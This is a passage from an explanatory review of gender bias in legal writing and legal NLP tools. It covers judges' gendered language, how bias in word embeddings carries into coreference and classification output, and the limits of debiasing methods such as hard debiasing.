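| Senior judge assigns the opinion to a woman | 38.3% | -1.7 points | -1.6 points |
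| Opinion cites at least one opinion by a woman | 38.3% | -1.0 point | -0.5 points |

The voting result covers 3,086 votes on reproductive rights, sex discrimination and sexual harassment. An effect of 4.1 points is about a third of the difference between judges appointed by Democratic and Republican presidents.

The reversal result in the table has more than one possible explanation. On average, appeals judges reverse female district judges less often than male ones, and this gap shrinks by almost half when the appeals judge's slant is one standard deviation higher. High-slant judges reverse men and women at about the same rate, while low-slant judges reverse women less. Women's rulings may be better and high-slant judges may not give them credit, or the rulings may be equally good and low-slant judges may be harder on men. Ash and colleagues acknowledged that they could not tell which,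 because they had no independent measure of a ruling's quality.

By custom, the most senior judge in the majority chooses who writes the opinion. In the assignment result, slant matters much less than the senior judge's own sex. When that judge is a woman, a woman is 13.4 points more likely to write the opinion, partly because senior judges can assign opinions to themselves.

The citation result is the weakest. It is significant only at the 10% level, and it is no longer significant when the slant score excludes gender-related opinions or the analysis drops the four disputed circuits. Judges are also not randomly assigned to write opinions, so high-slant judges may write opinions for which there are fewer relevant precedents by women.

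The best argument that slant captures something about the judge is that it predicts votes in other cases, which are assigned more or less at random. That would be odd if slant recorded only the facts of the judge's past cases. Differences in career dates do not explain the effect on votes, because it was slightly larger, at 5.2 points, when the researchers compared judges who had served in similar courts and periods.

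Ash and colleagues mention in a footnote one way the factual explanation could still hold. Years of hearing cases about working men and housewives might both raise a judge's slant and change how that judge votes. They call this possible but unintuitive. Random assignment also leaves a simpler gap, because it determines which cases judges hear, while slant is measured from the opinions they write. Senior judges decide who writes each opinion, so a judge who regularly received the employment cases would have different facts to report from a colleague on the same court.

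### Gender attitudes or general conservatism?

Slant could also reflect general conservatism. It hardly differs between judges appointed by Democratic and Republican presidents, but high-slant judges voted more conservatively in divisive cases unrelated to gender, such as those on campaign finance. That effect was 2.7 points, about two-thirds of the effect in gender-related cases. The effect in gender-related cases was still 4.0 points after adjusting for each judge's record in the unrelated cases. Slant made no clear difference in a random sample of all appeals. Politics therefore seems to account for only a small part of the effect on gender-related votes.

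Ash and colleagues concluded that slant captures attitudes specific to gender, but one of their results fits this poorly. High-slant judges were 1.2 points more likely to reverse district judges from racial minorities relative to other district judges, slightly more than the effect for female district judges. Slant may partly reflect a broader attitude to colleagues who are unlike the traditional judge.

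The researchers also tested how much unmeasured characteristics would have to matter, relative to the measured ones, to eliminate each effect. For reversals, they would have to matter at least four times as much. For assignments and citations, they could eliminate the effect even if they mattered less than the measured ones, under every assumption tried.

The sample limits all of these results, because the effects were not consistently robust when the researchers included judges with less text. Each judge also has only one score for a whole career, so the study cannot show whether judges' votes changed after their writing did. Law clerks draft many opinions too, although adjusting for the share of women among a judge's clerks barely changed the voting result. Ash and colleagues cautioned that they had no evidence that making judges write in less stereotyped language would change their decisions.

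*Do Judges Favor Their Own Ethnicity and Gender* (Chen, Siddiqi and colleagues, 2021) found a related pattern for litigants in Kenya, where courts also assign judges at random. It covered 29,571 cases and 352 judges. One standard deviation more slant against women was associated with a 2-point lower chance of winning for women defendants, but there was no relationship for plaintiffs. This doesn't fit well with a simple explanation based on attitudes, because a judge who is biased against women should be biased against them as both defendants and plaintiffs.

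### Parents in Australian family courts

Akand, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity on the bench*, studied judges' language without using embeddings. They analysed how judges discussed each parent's capacity to care for a child in 2,530 Australian custody and parenting judgments from 2001 to 2021. To isolate the judge's own words, their software removed quoted reports and earlier decisions. It then separated sentences that mention only the mother from those that mention only the father, producing one or two documents per case and 4,330 in total.

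The researchers then fitted a structural topic model, which groups words that tend to occur together into topics and estimates how each topic's share of the text varies with the parent's sex, the judge's sex and the year. The table shows six of the twelve topics, with figures for male judges.

| Topic | Some of its typical words | Share in text about mothers compared with fathers |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions and care | mother, child, capacity | +16.1 points |
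| Father's engagement | father, child, time | -15.7 points |
| Child support | husband, income, pay | -9.1 points |
| Marital property | wife, property, contribution | +8.7 points |
| Evidence and cross-examination | evidence, accept, witness | +1.4 points |
| Risk, abuse and violence | risk, abuse, harm | -1.1 points |

The four large differences are in topics whose typical words include "mother", "father", "wife" or "husband". The researchers had used such words to sort the sentences, so a topic built around "mother" is bound to take up more of the text about mothers. Baker Gillis's word lists are circular in the same way. Topics without such words differ by only about a point. Not all of these differences are due to chance, which would produce about five estimates that pass the 10% significance threshold, whereas 27 of the model's 48 did. But their meaning is unclear. Akand and colleagues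 suggested that courts may hold mothers to a higher standard of proof, but a judge might also discuss a mother's evidence more because she gave more of it.

The comparison between judges avoids the circularity. In text about fathers, women judges devoted 2.3 points more than men to co-parenting arrangements and 3.3 points more to child support, while men devoted 2.1 points more to judicial reasoning. However, the model does not adjust for the level of court or the type of dispute. "Appeal" and "primary judge" are typical of the judicial reasoning topic, so more men may simply have sat on appeals.

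Facts and attitudes are especially hard to distinguish here because the facts differ between mothers and fathers. After parents separate in Australia, mothers have sole responsibility for children in 27% of cases and fathers in 2%, according to figures that Akand and colleagues cite. A court deciding who should look after a child can hardly avoid discussing who has done so until now. A judge would reveal an attitude by giving a father more credit than a mother for the same task.

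Some individual judgments suggest that this happens. In one, the court accepted a father's limited help with homework as reasonable because he wanted to spend quality time with the child. In another, the court was satisfied that a father could care for his children with the help of his new wife. The University of New South Wales press release on the study, *AI reveals gender bias in family courts*, includes praise for fathers' limited involvement among the results of the AI analysis, but that point comes from reading individual cases, and the topic model did not test it. The researchers also could not tell whether the differences in language affected who won.

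### From individual judges to a pooled embedding

Legal software normally uses a single embedding trained on the opinions of many judges together. The slant study explains why judges differ from each other, but a pooled embedding mostly reflects what their opinions have in common, which can have a different cause. For example, the average slant of 0.186 could come entirely from the facts of the cases even if every difference between judges came from their attitudes.

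Female judges' slant was half a standard deviation, or about 0.07, lower than male judges'. With 17 women among the 139 judges, this implies an average of about 0.19 for the men and 0.13 for the women. As a rough estimate, if every judge had written as the women did, the overall average would have fallen by about a third. The remaining two-thirds could come from the facts of the cases or from stereotypes that male and female judges share.

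The association could also come from word frequency. The typical male word on the list appears about 1.1 million times in the full corpus, and the typical female word about 25,000 times. Career words are also about eight times as common as family words. Valentini and colleagues found that frequent words can lean male even in shuffled text, so the gender and career-family directions may partly coincide because both separate rare words from common ones. This would affect the average more than the differences between judges, unless the frequency imbalance were much larger in some judges' writing than in others'.

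The Australian study provides even less evidence about a pooled American embedding, because it covers one issue in one country's family courts. Baker Gillis found that the association between men and employment words faded as women entered the workforce. This fits the factual explanation, but attitudes to working women also changed over the same century.

Split decisions would allow a more direct comparison. When a judge dissents, two judges describe the same people and evidence, so differences in how they write about a woman in the case cannot come from the facts. About 11% of the panel decisions Ash and colleagues examined had a dissent or a separate concurring opinion. That is probably too little text to train a separate embedding on each judge's dissents, but it may be enough to compare high-slant and low-slant judges as groups. Dissents are often shorter and focus on the point in dispute,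 so the comparison would have to match passages about the same events. A detail that one judge includes and the other omits would then count as a difference between the judges, even if the detail is true.

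## Does bias in an embedding reach the output of a legal tool?

An association between gender and work in an embedding matters to a user of legal software only if it changes what the software returns, which depends heavily on the task. A program that decides whom a pronoun refers to may have little other information to use, while a program that classifies a whole opinion has thousands of other words. Experiments on general-purpose software show that word vectors can change how a program resolves pronouns, but there is much less evidence from legal tools.

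### From vectors to an answer

In the sentence "The judge told the clerk that she had misread the order," a coreference program has to link "she" to either the judge or the clerk. Neural programs typically score both candidates and choose the higher-scoring one. The scores depend partly on the vectors for "judge", "clerk" and "she".

Suppose a program must decide whether a pronoun refers to a judge or a clerk and, with invented numbers, everything apart from gender gives the judge a score of 1.1 and the clerk 1.0. If "judge" leans male and "clerk" leans female, the word "she" might lower the judge's score by 0.2 and raise the clerk's by 0.2. The program would then choose the clerk, by 1.2 to 0.9. With "he", it would choose the judge, by 1.3 to 0.8. Because the program must pick one person, a weak association is enough to reverse a narrow lead. It would not change the answer if the rest of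 the passage put the judge 3 points ahead.

A simple text classifier dilutes the same association. One common design averages the vectors of all the words in a document and converts the average into a probability *p*, for example the probability that a court granted a motion:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=b+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\theta\cdot v_i$$

Here *vᵢ* is the vector of word *i*, *n* is the number of words, and the program learns *θ* and *b* from labelled examples. The left-hand side is the log-odds. Suppose replacing "he" with "she" changes a word's contribution *θ·v* by -2. In an opinion of 1,000 words, replacing 20 such pronouns changes the log-odds by 20 × (-2)/1,000 = -0.04. This lowers a probability of 50% to 49%, and one of 90% to 89.6%.

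Only documents very close to the cut-off would change category. If the log-odds of a collection of opinions were spread evenly between -4 and 4, a shift of 0.04 would reclassify about one opinion in 200. The effect is larger in short texts. In a 20-word docket entry (a line in the court's log of a case) with two gendered words, the same swap shifts the log-odds by 0.2, which lowers a probability of 50% to 45%.

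Men's and women's cases also differ in words other than pronouns. If "husband" and "children" push the score in the same direction as "she", a test that swaps only the pronouns will underestimate the total shift.

A search engine falls somewhere between these cases. It ranks opinions by their similarity to a query, so a tiny change in score matters only when two opinions are nearly tied. The change could then determine which of them appears on the first page of results.

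### Pronouns and occupations

*Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2018) introduced WinoBias, a test of whether coreference programs rely on stereotypes about jobs. Each of its 3,160 sentences mentions two people by occupation, drawn from a list of 40. In "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients", "he" is the physician, which fits the stereotype. Changing "he" to "she" goes against the stereotype, but the pronoun still refers to the physician. Working out who is meant in that sentence requires some knowledge of the world, while grammar alone is enough in others, such as "The secretary called the physician and told him about a new patient".

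The researchers tested three programs: one that used hand-written rules, one that learned from features such as word combinations, and a neural one that used word vectors. They scored each program with F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that combines the share of its links that are correct with the share of all correct links that it finds. On average, the programs scored 21.1 points higher on sentences that fit the stereotype than on those that did not.

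This gap alone is weak evidence of bias from embeddings, because the rule-based program had the largest gap and used no word vectors. Such programs often use a list of how frequently each noun occurs as male or female in web text. The neural program's training examples were also unbalanced. Over 80% of the people referred to with a gendered pronoun were male, and mentions of men were more than twice as likely to include a job title as mentions of women.

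Zhao and colleagues then replaced people's names with placeholders and retrained the neural program with debiased vectors, with an added copy of the training text in which they had swapped male and female words, or with both.

| Version of the neural program | Gap where meaning settles the answer | Gap where grammar does |
|---|---|---|
| Placeholders only | 21.3 | 16.1 |
| Debiased vectors | 7.9 | 0.9 |
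| Gender-swapped training text added | 5.9 | 2.8 |
| Both changes | 1.1 | 2.1 |

The second row is unusually direct evidence that vectors affect output, because the gap shrank by 13 to 15 points while the training examples stayed the same. However, the researchers did not report whether the replacement vectors differed from the originals only in gender, so other differences may have contributed. The third row shows that the training examples matter about as much.

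WinoBias sentences are designed to be hard, and ordinary text usually contains more evidence about whom a pronoun refers to. When Zhao and colleagues swapped the genders in a standard collection of annotated text, the neural program's score fell only from 66.4 to 65.9. They concluded that systems often ignore gender when they have enough other evidence. Court opinions repeat names and roles, so they may provide plenty of this evidence, but an average score over all pronouns could hide serious errors in the few ambiguous ones.

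The 40 occupations in the WinoBias test include "lawyer", as a mostly male job, and "clerk", as a mostly female one, but not "judge". The employment figures behind the "clerk" label don't describe law clerks. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025), a survey of such tests, advises caution in generalising from WinoBias to real uses.

*Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (Rudinger, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018), a separate paper with almost the same title, described a similar test called Winogender. Its 720 sentences cover 60 occupations and pair each worker with a person who has no stereotyped job, such as a paramedic with a passenger. Crowd workers checked the sentences, and their individual answers matched the intended ones 94.9% of the time. Changing "he" to "she" should therefore not change whom the pronoun refers to.

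Changing the pronoun affected the results of all three programs tested. The rule-based program resolved 68% of the paired sentences differently, the statistical one 28% and the neural one 13%. The programs' choices also correlated with employment figures, at 0.55 for the rule-based program and 0.31 for the other two.

A program forced to choose one answer can exaggerate an imbalance. Women were 38.5% of American managers at the time but only about 5% of the managers in the web text behind the noun list, and none of the three programs ever matched "she" with the manager. If a program always picks the likelier answer, even a fairly weak association between judges and men could keep it from ever matching "she" with the judge.

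Rudinger and colleagues cautioned that their test can reveal bias in a program but cannot prove its absence. Both tests date from 2018, so their percentages apply to the software of that time.

### Predicting a job from a biography

The evidence from classifying whole texts is more mixed. In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) collected 397,340 online biographies of people in 28 occupations, including attorneys and paralegals. They removed each biography's first sentence, which names the person's job, and trained classifiers to predict the job from the rest. A recruiter might use such a classifier to find candidates.

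The researchers compared three ways of representing the text. The first, called bag-of-words, recorded only which words were present. The second averaged the word vectors, much like the classifier in the formula above. The third fed the vectors into a neural network that processes words in order and gives some more weight than others.

They measured the difference between the shares of women and men in each job whom the program classified correctly. With bag-of-words, the program recognised 71% of the male surgeons but only 54.5% of the female ones. Women were 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data, so their share of the surgeons whom the program recognised was

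$$\frac{0.146\times 0.545}{0.146\times 0.545+0.854\times 0.71}\approx 11.6\%$$

An employer who used the program to find surgeons would start with a pool that was even more male than the profession.

Such gaps correlated with the gender balance of the occupations to a similar degree for all three representations (0.85 for bag-of-words, 0.86 for averaged vectors and 0.82 for the neural network). Bag-of-words uses no embedding, so a program can learn the pattern from labelled biographies alone. If most surgeons in the training examples are men, "he" is useful evidence that someone is a surgeon.

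Another experiment gives more reason to suspect the vectors. De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted first names, swapped words such as "he" and "she", and counted how many predictions changed. The share was 5.5% for bag-of-words and 12.2% for averaged word vectors. Deleting the names may account for part of the change. The neural network also used word vectors, but only 4.6% of its predictions changed, so the design of the rest of the program can matter more than whether it uses an embedding.

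These percentages are much higher than one in 200, but the median biography has only 72 words, and the program must choose among 28 jobs, some of them very similar. A court opinion of several thousand words should dilute the effect more.

Deleting gendered words from the training biographies reduced but did not eliminate the gaps, and it did not lower accuracy much. A program could still predict the subject's gender correctly about two-thirds of the time, partly from words such as "husband" and "women".

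The neural network trained on text without "she" gave the word more weight in biographies that contained it than a network trained on text that included it. The researchers attributed this to the embedding, which places "she" near related words that remained in the training text. A legal tool could therefore still respond to pronouns even if its developer removed them from the labelled examples.

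### Does a high bias score predict biased output?

Measuring an embedding's bias with WEAT takes less work than testing the finished tool. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* tested whether the WEAT measurement can replace the test of the tool. The researchers made embeddings more or less biased by removing selected sentences from the training text, or by moving chosen word vectors closer together or further apart. They then trained programs on each embedding and compared the WEAT results with the gaps in the programs' performance.

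For coreference, they found a moderate correlation between bias in the embedding and bias in the application with word2vec, but none with fastText, which builds each word's vector partly from fragments of its spelling. For hate speech detection, they found no consistent correlation in English or Spanish. In some conditions the correlation was negative. They advised developers to test for bias in the application itself.

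Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, objected that the two sides of the comparison had measured different biases. The WEAT tests compared career with family, or mathematics and science with the arts, whereas WinoBias is about occupations. Katô and Miyao therefore repeated the experiment using WinoBias's occupations and the words "he", "him", "she" and "her". They generated 45 embeddings with different degrees of bias.

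| Words in the WEAT | Rank correlation with the WinoBias gap, word2vec | Same, fastText |
|---|---|---|
| WinoBias occupations | 0.83 to 0.91 | 0.88 to 0.91 |
| Career and family | -0.11 to 0.09 | -0.20 to -0.09 |
| Mathematics and arts | -0.13 to 0.11 | -0.22 to -0.08 |

For the top row, Katô and Miyao deliberately strengthened or weakened the link between these jobs and pronouns, and the program's errors changed accordingly. This is stronger evidence than a correlation between two scores alone. It agrees with the experiment by Zhao and colleagues and makes a good case that the association can reach the output of a coreference program. However, the deliberate changes probably covered a wider range of bias than ordinary embeddings do, which tends to raise a correlation.

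Matthews and colleagues suggested that the strong career-family association with first names might make legal coreference programs especially prone to biased predictions. In Katô and Miyao's experiment, which used general male and female words because WinoBias has no first names, the career-family score was almost useless for predicting such errors. The association of "judge", "clerk" and "attorney" with "he" and "she" would be a much better warning sign for errors about judges.

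Even the matched test cannot replace testing the program itself. An embedding with a WEAT score of zero still produced a gap of about 10 points on WinoBias. For hate speech, matching the words helped little, and correlations for gender ranged from -0.14 to 0.33. Katô and Miyao suggested that a hateful word does not necessarily make a message hateful, so the associations of single words may be a poor guide to how a program judges whole texts. They could not confirm this explanation, but it fits the dilution described above, and most legal classification also works on whole texts.

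### The same question for contextual models

Contextual models add another stage. A developer usually takes a model such as BERT, which has already learned from a large corpus, and fine-tunes it, which means training it further on labelled examples of the task. Bias in the final program can come from either stage.

*On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations* (Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2022) compared bias measured in 19 models themselves with bias measured in toxicity detection, hate speech detection or generated text. Few of the correlations between the two were significantly positive. For gender, the correlations involving toxicity and sentiment ranged from -0.28 to 0.54.

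Matching the subject of the bias measure to that of the task again strengthened the correlation in some cases. When the researchers measured the models' associations with toxic words instead of unpleasant ones, the correlation with gender differences in the toxicity of generated text rose from 0.21 to 0.91. For toxicity detection, the correlation was still only 0.04. None of the 19 models had been debiased, so this study, unlike Katô and Miyao's, compares existing models and does not show the effect of changing the bias.

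A bias measurement also depends on the text used to calculate it. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) re-examined an internal measure that had correlated strongly with biased output when researchers calculated both on the same dataset. Calculating the internal measure on WinoBias instead reduced the variation shared by the two measures to 2.5%. A bias score from general text may therefore be a poor guide to bias in a legal tool's output, even if the underlying model performs well on court opinions.

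Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, altered a contextual model called RoBERTa before fine-tuning it on the biographies that De-Arteaga's group had collected, with pronouns removed. They added random noise to the model's word vectors, applied a debiasing method at different strengths, or skipped the earlier training and started from random numbers.

These changes considerably altered the bias inside the model but had little effect on the final classifier. Across occupations, the gender gaps of a classifier built on the trained model correlated at 0.93 with those of a classifier built from scratch. After debiasing, the classifier was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon whose biography used "he" as one whose biography used "she".

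The labelled biographies explained most of the gaps between women and men. In a regression, a reduction in internal bias as large as debiasing achieved for nurses was associated with only a 0.5% change in the ratio of correct predictions for women and men. A 10% increase in the share of women's biographies within an occupation was associated with a 6.5% change. Yet balancing men's and women's biographies hardly changed the pre-trained model's output. The gender balance probably reflects other differences, such as how men and women in the same job describe their work.

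*On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) reports a more encouraging result. When a model was fine-tuned to reduce bias on one task and then trained on another without further precautions, the benefit could carry over, including to biographies and coreference. Steed and colleagues noted that this is compatible with their own result, because the successful correction was made through fine-tuning, whereas their debiasing changed only the word vectors.

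Later work mostly supports the sceptical view. *How Far Can It Go?* (Tokpo, Delobelle and colleagues, 2023) tested three ways of debiasing BERT and a similar model, ALBERT. None of them consistently changed the bias of text classifiers unless the researchers also intervened during fine-tuning. The two internal measures of bias also gave conflicting results about which methods had worked.

A more recent measure cannot settle the matter because of how it works. Sabir and Sharma (2025), in *Exploring Gender Bias Beyond Occupational Titles*, combined a language model's probability for a pronoun with the similarity between the vectors for the pronoun and words in its context:

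$$\text{score}=P(\text{pronoun}\mid\text{sentence})^{\,1-\text{similarity}}$$

If "chef" is closer to "her" than to "him" in the embedding, the exponent raises the score for "her" by definition. The score can help show which words carry a gender association, but its link to the embedding is not evidence that the association would have reached the model's output without the exponent.

It is fairly well established that bias in static embeddings affects the output of coreference systems. In classifiers, especially fine-tuned contextual models, the labelled examples seem to matter more than the embeddings. A legal classifier trained on past decisions could treat men and women differently even if its embeddings were neutral.

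### From a miscounted motion to a settlement

Matthews and colleagues did not test any legal tool that used their embeddings. They illustrated the possible harm with a hypothetical program that reads court records and reports how often motions succeed. In their example, the program relies on racially biased vectors and undercounts successful motions in a particularly diverse jurisdiction. Lawyers there see a low success rate and advise their clients to settle when they would otherwise have continued with the motion.

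The example is about race, but they gave a similar warning about gender elsewhere in the paper. They considered such errors more dangerous in summaries of many cases than in single documents, because the user does not see the underlying text. That seems right, since a lawyer can notice a program's mistake about an order by reading the order, but not by looking at a success rate.

For the gender version to happen, each of these conditions would have to hold:

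1. The program's vectors associate gender with words for success and failure, and training on labelled orders does not override the association. The grant-deny tests by Matthews and colleagues give some support for such a link.
2. The association changes how the program reads individual orders. This is doubtful when an order plainly states that the court denies the motion, because the gender cue then competes with much stronger evidence.
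3. The errors run mainly in one direction. If the program missed some of women's successes but counted an equal number of their failures as successes, the overall rate would be right.
4. The errors are frequent enough to affect the totals, even though companies and public bodies, which have no gender, file many of the motions.
5. The totals are wrong by enough to mislead a lawyer about the client's chances.
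6. The lawyer relies on the figure and changes the advice, and the client accepts it.

The middle conditions are hard to meet, as an example shows. Suppose 40% of motions succeed for men and women alike. The program finds 95% of men's successes but only 90% of women's, and makes no other errors. In a court where women file 30% of the motions, the reported success rate is 40% × (0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.90) = 37.4%. Where women file half of them, it is 37.0%. The bias creates a difference of only 0.4 percentage points between the two courts.

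The effect is larger if the program reports results separately by gender, with success rates of 38% for men and 36% for women, but few lawyers would recommend a settlement because of a two-point difference. To make women's success rate appear to be 30% instead of 40%, the program would have to miss a quarter of their successful motions. An error rate that high should be easy to detect in a test if someone checks the results for women separately.

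The scenario also fits gender somewhat less well than race. Racial composition varies greatly from one jurisdiction to another, so a racially biased program could make some places look much worse than others. Women's share of litigants probably varies more between areas of law than between jurisdictions, so a gender-biased program would be more likely to distort a comparison between, say, family law and commercial law. A lawyer rarely needs that comparison when deciding whether to continue with a motion.

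The scenario is still possible, and even a small bias could matter in a search for precedents if it left out a case the lawyer needed. But the embedding tests show, at most, that part of the first condition holds.

### Gender gaps in legal prediction

Researchers have also looked for gender gaps in legal prediction directly. Chalkidis, Pasini and colleagues (2022), in *FairLex*, explained that they chose this approach because bias in word representations "may not impact the treatment of individuals". They assembled four datasets from the European Court of Human Rights, the US Supreme Court, the Swiss Federal Supreme Court and Chinese criminal courts. Two of them record gender:

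| | European Court of Human Rights | Chinese criminal courts |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | About 11,000 | About 100,000 |
| Whose gender | The person who brought the case | The defendant |
| What the program predicts | Which human rights articles the state violated, if any | How severe the crime was, in six bands of prison term |

In both tasks, the programs predict a court's decision from the facts of the case, whereas Matthews and colleagues had in mind extracting the outcome from an order that states it. Indirect evidence such as gender could therefore have more influence in these tasks than in extraction.

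Chalkidis and colleagues defined a fair program as one that performs about equally well for each group. They trained contextual models for each dataset and then fine-tuned them. They found clear disparities between groups in many cases, a result that combines all the attributes they studied, including gender, age, region and language. They also tried several training methods designed to help the group with the worst results, but none guaranteed fairness or consistently reduced the disparities.

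Equal performance for men and women is a reasonable goal, but it does not guarantee equal treatment. A program that predicted overly long prison sentences for men and overly short ones for women could be equally accurate for both. Accuracy can also differ between men and women even if a program ignores every gendered word. Suppose that it is right in 80% of common cases and 60% of unusual ones. If 90% of men's cases but only 60% of women's are common, its accuracy will be 78% for men and 72% for women.

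The Chinese data came from an earlier study by Wang and colleagues, who tested neural programs for consistency across regions and genders. According to Chalkidis and colleagues, that study reported severe gaps between men and women, particularly for more serious crimes. This is the most specific evidence here of a gender gap in legal prediction. The word vectors could have caused the gap, but so could the mix of cases, the smaller number of women among defendants, or judges who sentenced men and women differently for similar conduct.

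*HALF* (2025) extends this kind of test to large language models, using 1,000 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Even measuring a gap can be hard. The applicant's gender was not recorded in 38.6% of the cases, so the researchers had another language model, o4-mini, infer it from the judgments, which reduced the share of unknowns to 15.1%. A check of 50 cases by hand found no obvious systematic errors. But if the model had guessed some genders from stereotyped details, such as a job, the test would have sorted those cases by stereotype instead of by gender. Fifty cases are too few to rule out occasional errors of this kind.

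None of these studies traces a gender gap in a legal tool to its embedding. Doing so requires comparing two versions of the same tool that differ only in their vectors, using the same labelled cases and the same test, much as Zhao and colleagues attempted for coreference. Experiments with debiased vectors on court decisions come closer, but their conclusions depend on whether debiasing really removes the gender association.

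## Can the association be removed?

Debiasing means changing an embedding, a model or its training text to weaken an unwanted association. The method for editing finished vectors is the same whether "judge" is associated with men because women judges are scarce, because of the generic "he" or because of courtroom vocabulary. Changing the training text, however, helps only if it addresses the cause. Most researchers have edited vectors, and the best-known method removes the association completely by one measure but hardly at all by another.

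### Hard debiasing

Bolukbasi and colleagues designed this method, called hard debiasing, and tried it on the Google News embedding. It starts with the gender direction, found from the ten word pairs described in the first section. For each pair *Dᵢ* it computes the average vector *μᵢ*, subtracts that average from both words, and combines the results in a matrix:

$$C=\sum_{i}\sum_{w\in D_i}\frac{(w-\mu_i)^{T}(w-\mu_i)}{|D_i|}$$

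The gender direction *g* is the first principal component of *C*, scaled to length 1.

The next step, neutralising, applies to every word that should have no gender. It subtracts the part of the vector that lies along *g* and rescales the rest to length 1:

$$w'=\frac{w-(w\cdot g)\,g}{\lVert w-(w\cdot g)\,g\rVert}$$

The last step, equalising, applies to pairs that should differ only in gender. It keeps what the two words have in common apart from gender, *ν*, and places them at equal distances on either side of it. With *μ* as the average of the pair, the new vectors are

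$$\nu=\mu-(\mu\cdot g)\,g,\qquad e'=\nu\pm\sqrt{1-\lVert\nu\rVert^{2}}\;g$$

Suppose a two-dimensional embedding has a gender direction *g* of (1, 0), pointing towards the male words, and the vector for "judge" is (0.6, 0.8). The gender component of "judge" is 0.6. Subtracting that component leaves (0, 0.8), and rescaling to unit length gives (0, 1).

| Stage | "judge" | "he" | "she" | Cosine of "judge" with "he" | Cosine of "judge" with "she" |
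|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (0.60, 0.80) | (0.80, 0.60) | (-0.28, 0.96) | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| After neutralising | (0, 1) | (0.80, 0.60) | (-0.28, 0.96) | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| After equalising | (0, 1) | (0.63, 0.78) | (-0.63, 0.78) | 0.78 | 0.78 |

Neutralising alone overshoots here and leaves "judge" closer to "she", because "he" and "she" also differ in the second number, which has nothing to do with *g*. Equalising removes that difference.

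The method needs a list of words to leave alone, since "mother" and "king" should keep their gender. Bolukbasi and colleagues picked 218 such words using dictionary definitions, then trained a classifier that extended the list to 6,449 of the embedding's 3 million entries. They described the choice of words as subjective and thought it should ideally suit the application. For example, "nursing" is gender-neutral when it means the job but not when it means feeding a baby. A developer of legal software would have to decide whether "pregnancy", "maternity" and "paternity" belong on the list, and neutralising them by mistake would erase legally relevant information.

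Equalising also erases some useful distinctions between words. "Grandfather" can mean to exempt people covered by an old rule from a new one, but "grandmother" has no such meaning. Losing this distinction hardly matters in news articles, but grandfather clauses are common in legislation. Bolukbasi and colleagues offered a softer version of the method that preserves more of the original similarities, but it removed less of the stereotyping.

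In the Google News embedding, hard debiasing reduced the share of stereotyped pairs among 150 automatically generated analogies from 19% to 6%. The debiased embedding completed "he is to doctor as she is to x" with "physician" instead of "nurse", and its scores on three standard quality tests changed by at most 0.4 points. However, analogies are a poor measure of bias, as the second section explained. Measuring the projection onto *g* is no better, because the method guarantees a score of zero for every neutralised word as long as the software works correctly. It also makes each neutralised word exactly as close to one member of an equalised pair as to the other.

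### What remains in the neighbours

Gonen and Goldberg (2019) argued in *Lipstick on a Pig* that the method mostly hides the bias, mainly because neutralising barely changes how similar neutral words are to each other. Suppose "nurse" and "receptionist" have a cosine of 0.60, and each has a gender component of 0.20. Neutralising subtracts 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04 from their dot product, and rescaling divides the result by 0.96, giving a new cosine of 0.58. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it has almost the same neighbours as before.

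They tested this on the hard-debiased Google News embedding and on GN-GloVe, which is trained to put gender information in the last number of each vector so that users can drop it. The researchers took the 500 most male and 500 most female of the supposedly neutral words, as measured in the original embedding, and used k-means to sort their debiased vectors into two groups. In another test, they trained a classifier on 1,000 gendered words and used it to predict whether 4,000 others had originally leaned male or female. Random guessing would be right about half the time in both tests.

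| Test | Google News, before | After hard debiasing | Ordinary GloVe | GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters that match the original lean | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Correct predictions for new words | 98.3% | 88.9% | 98.7% | 96.5% |
| Correlation between an occupation's original lean and its number of male-leaning neighbours | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.79 |

The career-family association also remained in both embeddings when Gonen and Goldberg used first names to represent gender. They reported only p-values, which do not measure the size of the association, so it may have weakened. The result is still a reason for caution with legal text, where Matthews and colleagues found their strongest career-family effects with first names.

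It is less clear how much of the remaining pattern counts as bias. The most female words in the Google News embedding included "bra", "breastfeeding" and "sew", and the most male ones included "rookie", "teammates" and "knee surgery". Many of these words would cluster by subject even in text without stereotypes. Bolukbasi and colleagues wanted to keep such associations, for instance among words about fashion or football. The experiments therefore show that gender is easy to recover from debiased vectors, but they don't separate stereotypes from ordinary differences in topic.

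A classifier can use the pattern either way. Gonen and Goldberg described a program that screens CVs and learns from stereotyped cues to prefer men, without using a person's gender. They considered this a more realistic danger than a link between a job and the word "she". That seems right for classifiers, but in coreference the link with "she" is the danger. Debiased vectors removed more than half of the stereotype gap in Zhao and colleagues' coreference program, so a method can leave most of the geometry intact and still prevent many pronoun errors.

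If "judge" is associated with men partly because it shares neighbours with "defendant", "trial" and "witness", it will stay close to those words after neutralising. A coreference program might stop linking judges to "he" more readily than to "she", but a classifier could still treat courtroom vocabulary as a sign that a passage is about men.

### Crime words in legislation

Sevim, Şahinuç and Koç (2022), in *Gender bias in legal corpora and debiasing it*, tried hard debiasing on legal embeddings. They started with Law2Vec, which Chalkidis and Kampas had trained on 123,066 legal documents and released in 2019. About 115,000 of those documents are British or European legislation, and only 68 files contain decisions of the US Supreme Court. (One file may hold many decisions.)

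Law2Vec's training text was not available as a single collection, so Sevim and colleagues compiled a similar corpus of 327,248 documents from the United Kingdom, the European Union, Canada, Australia and Japan. They left out Supreme Court decisions because they reasoned that court decisions describe real events and so reflect who actually commits crimes, whereas legislation ought to be neutral. They trained one word2vec embedding on the whole corpus and a separate one on each of its five parts, using English translations of the Japanese documents.

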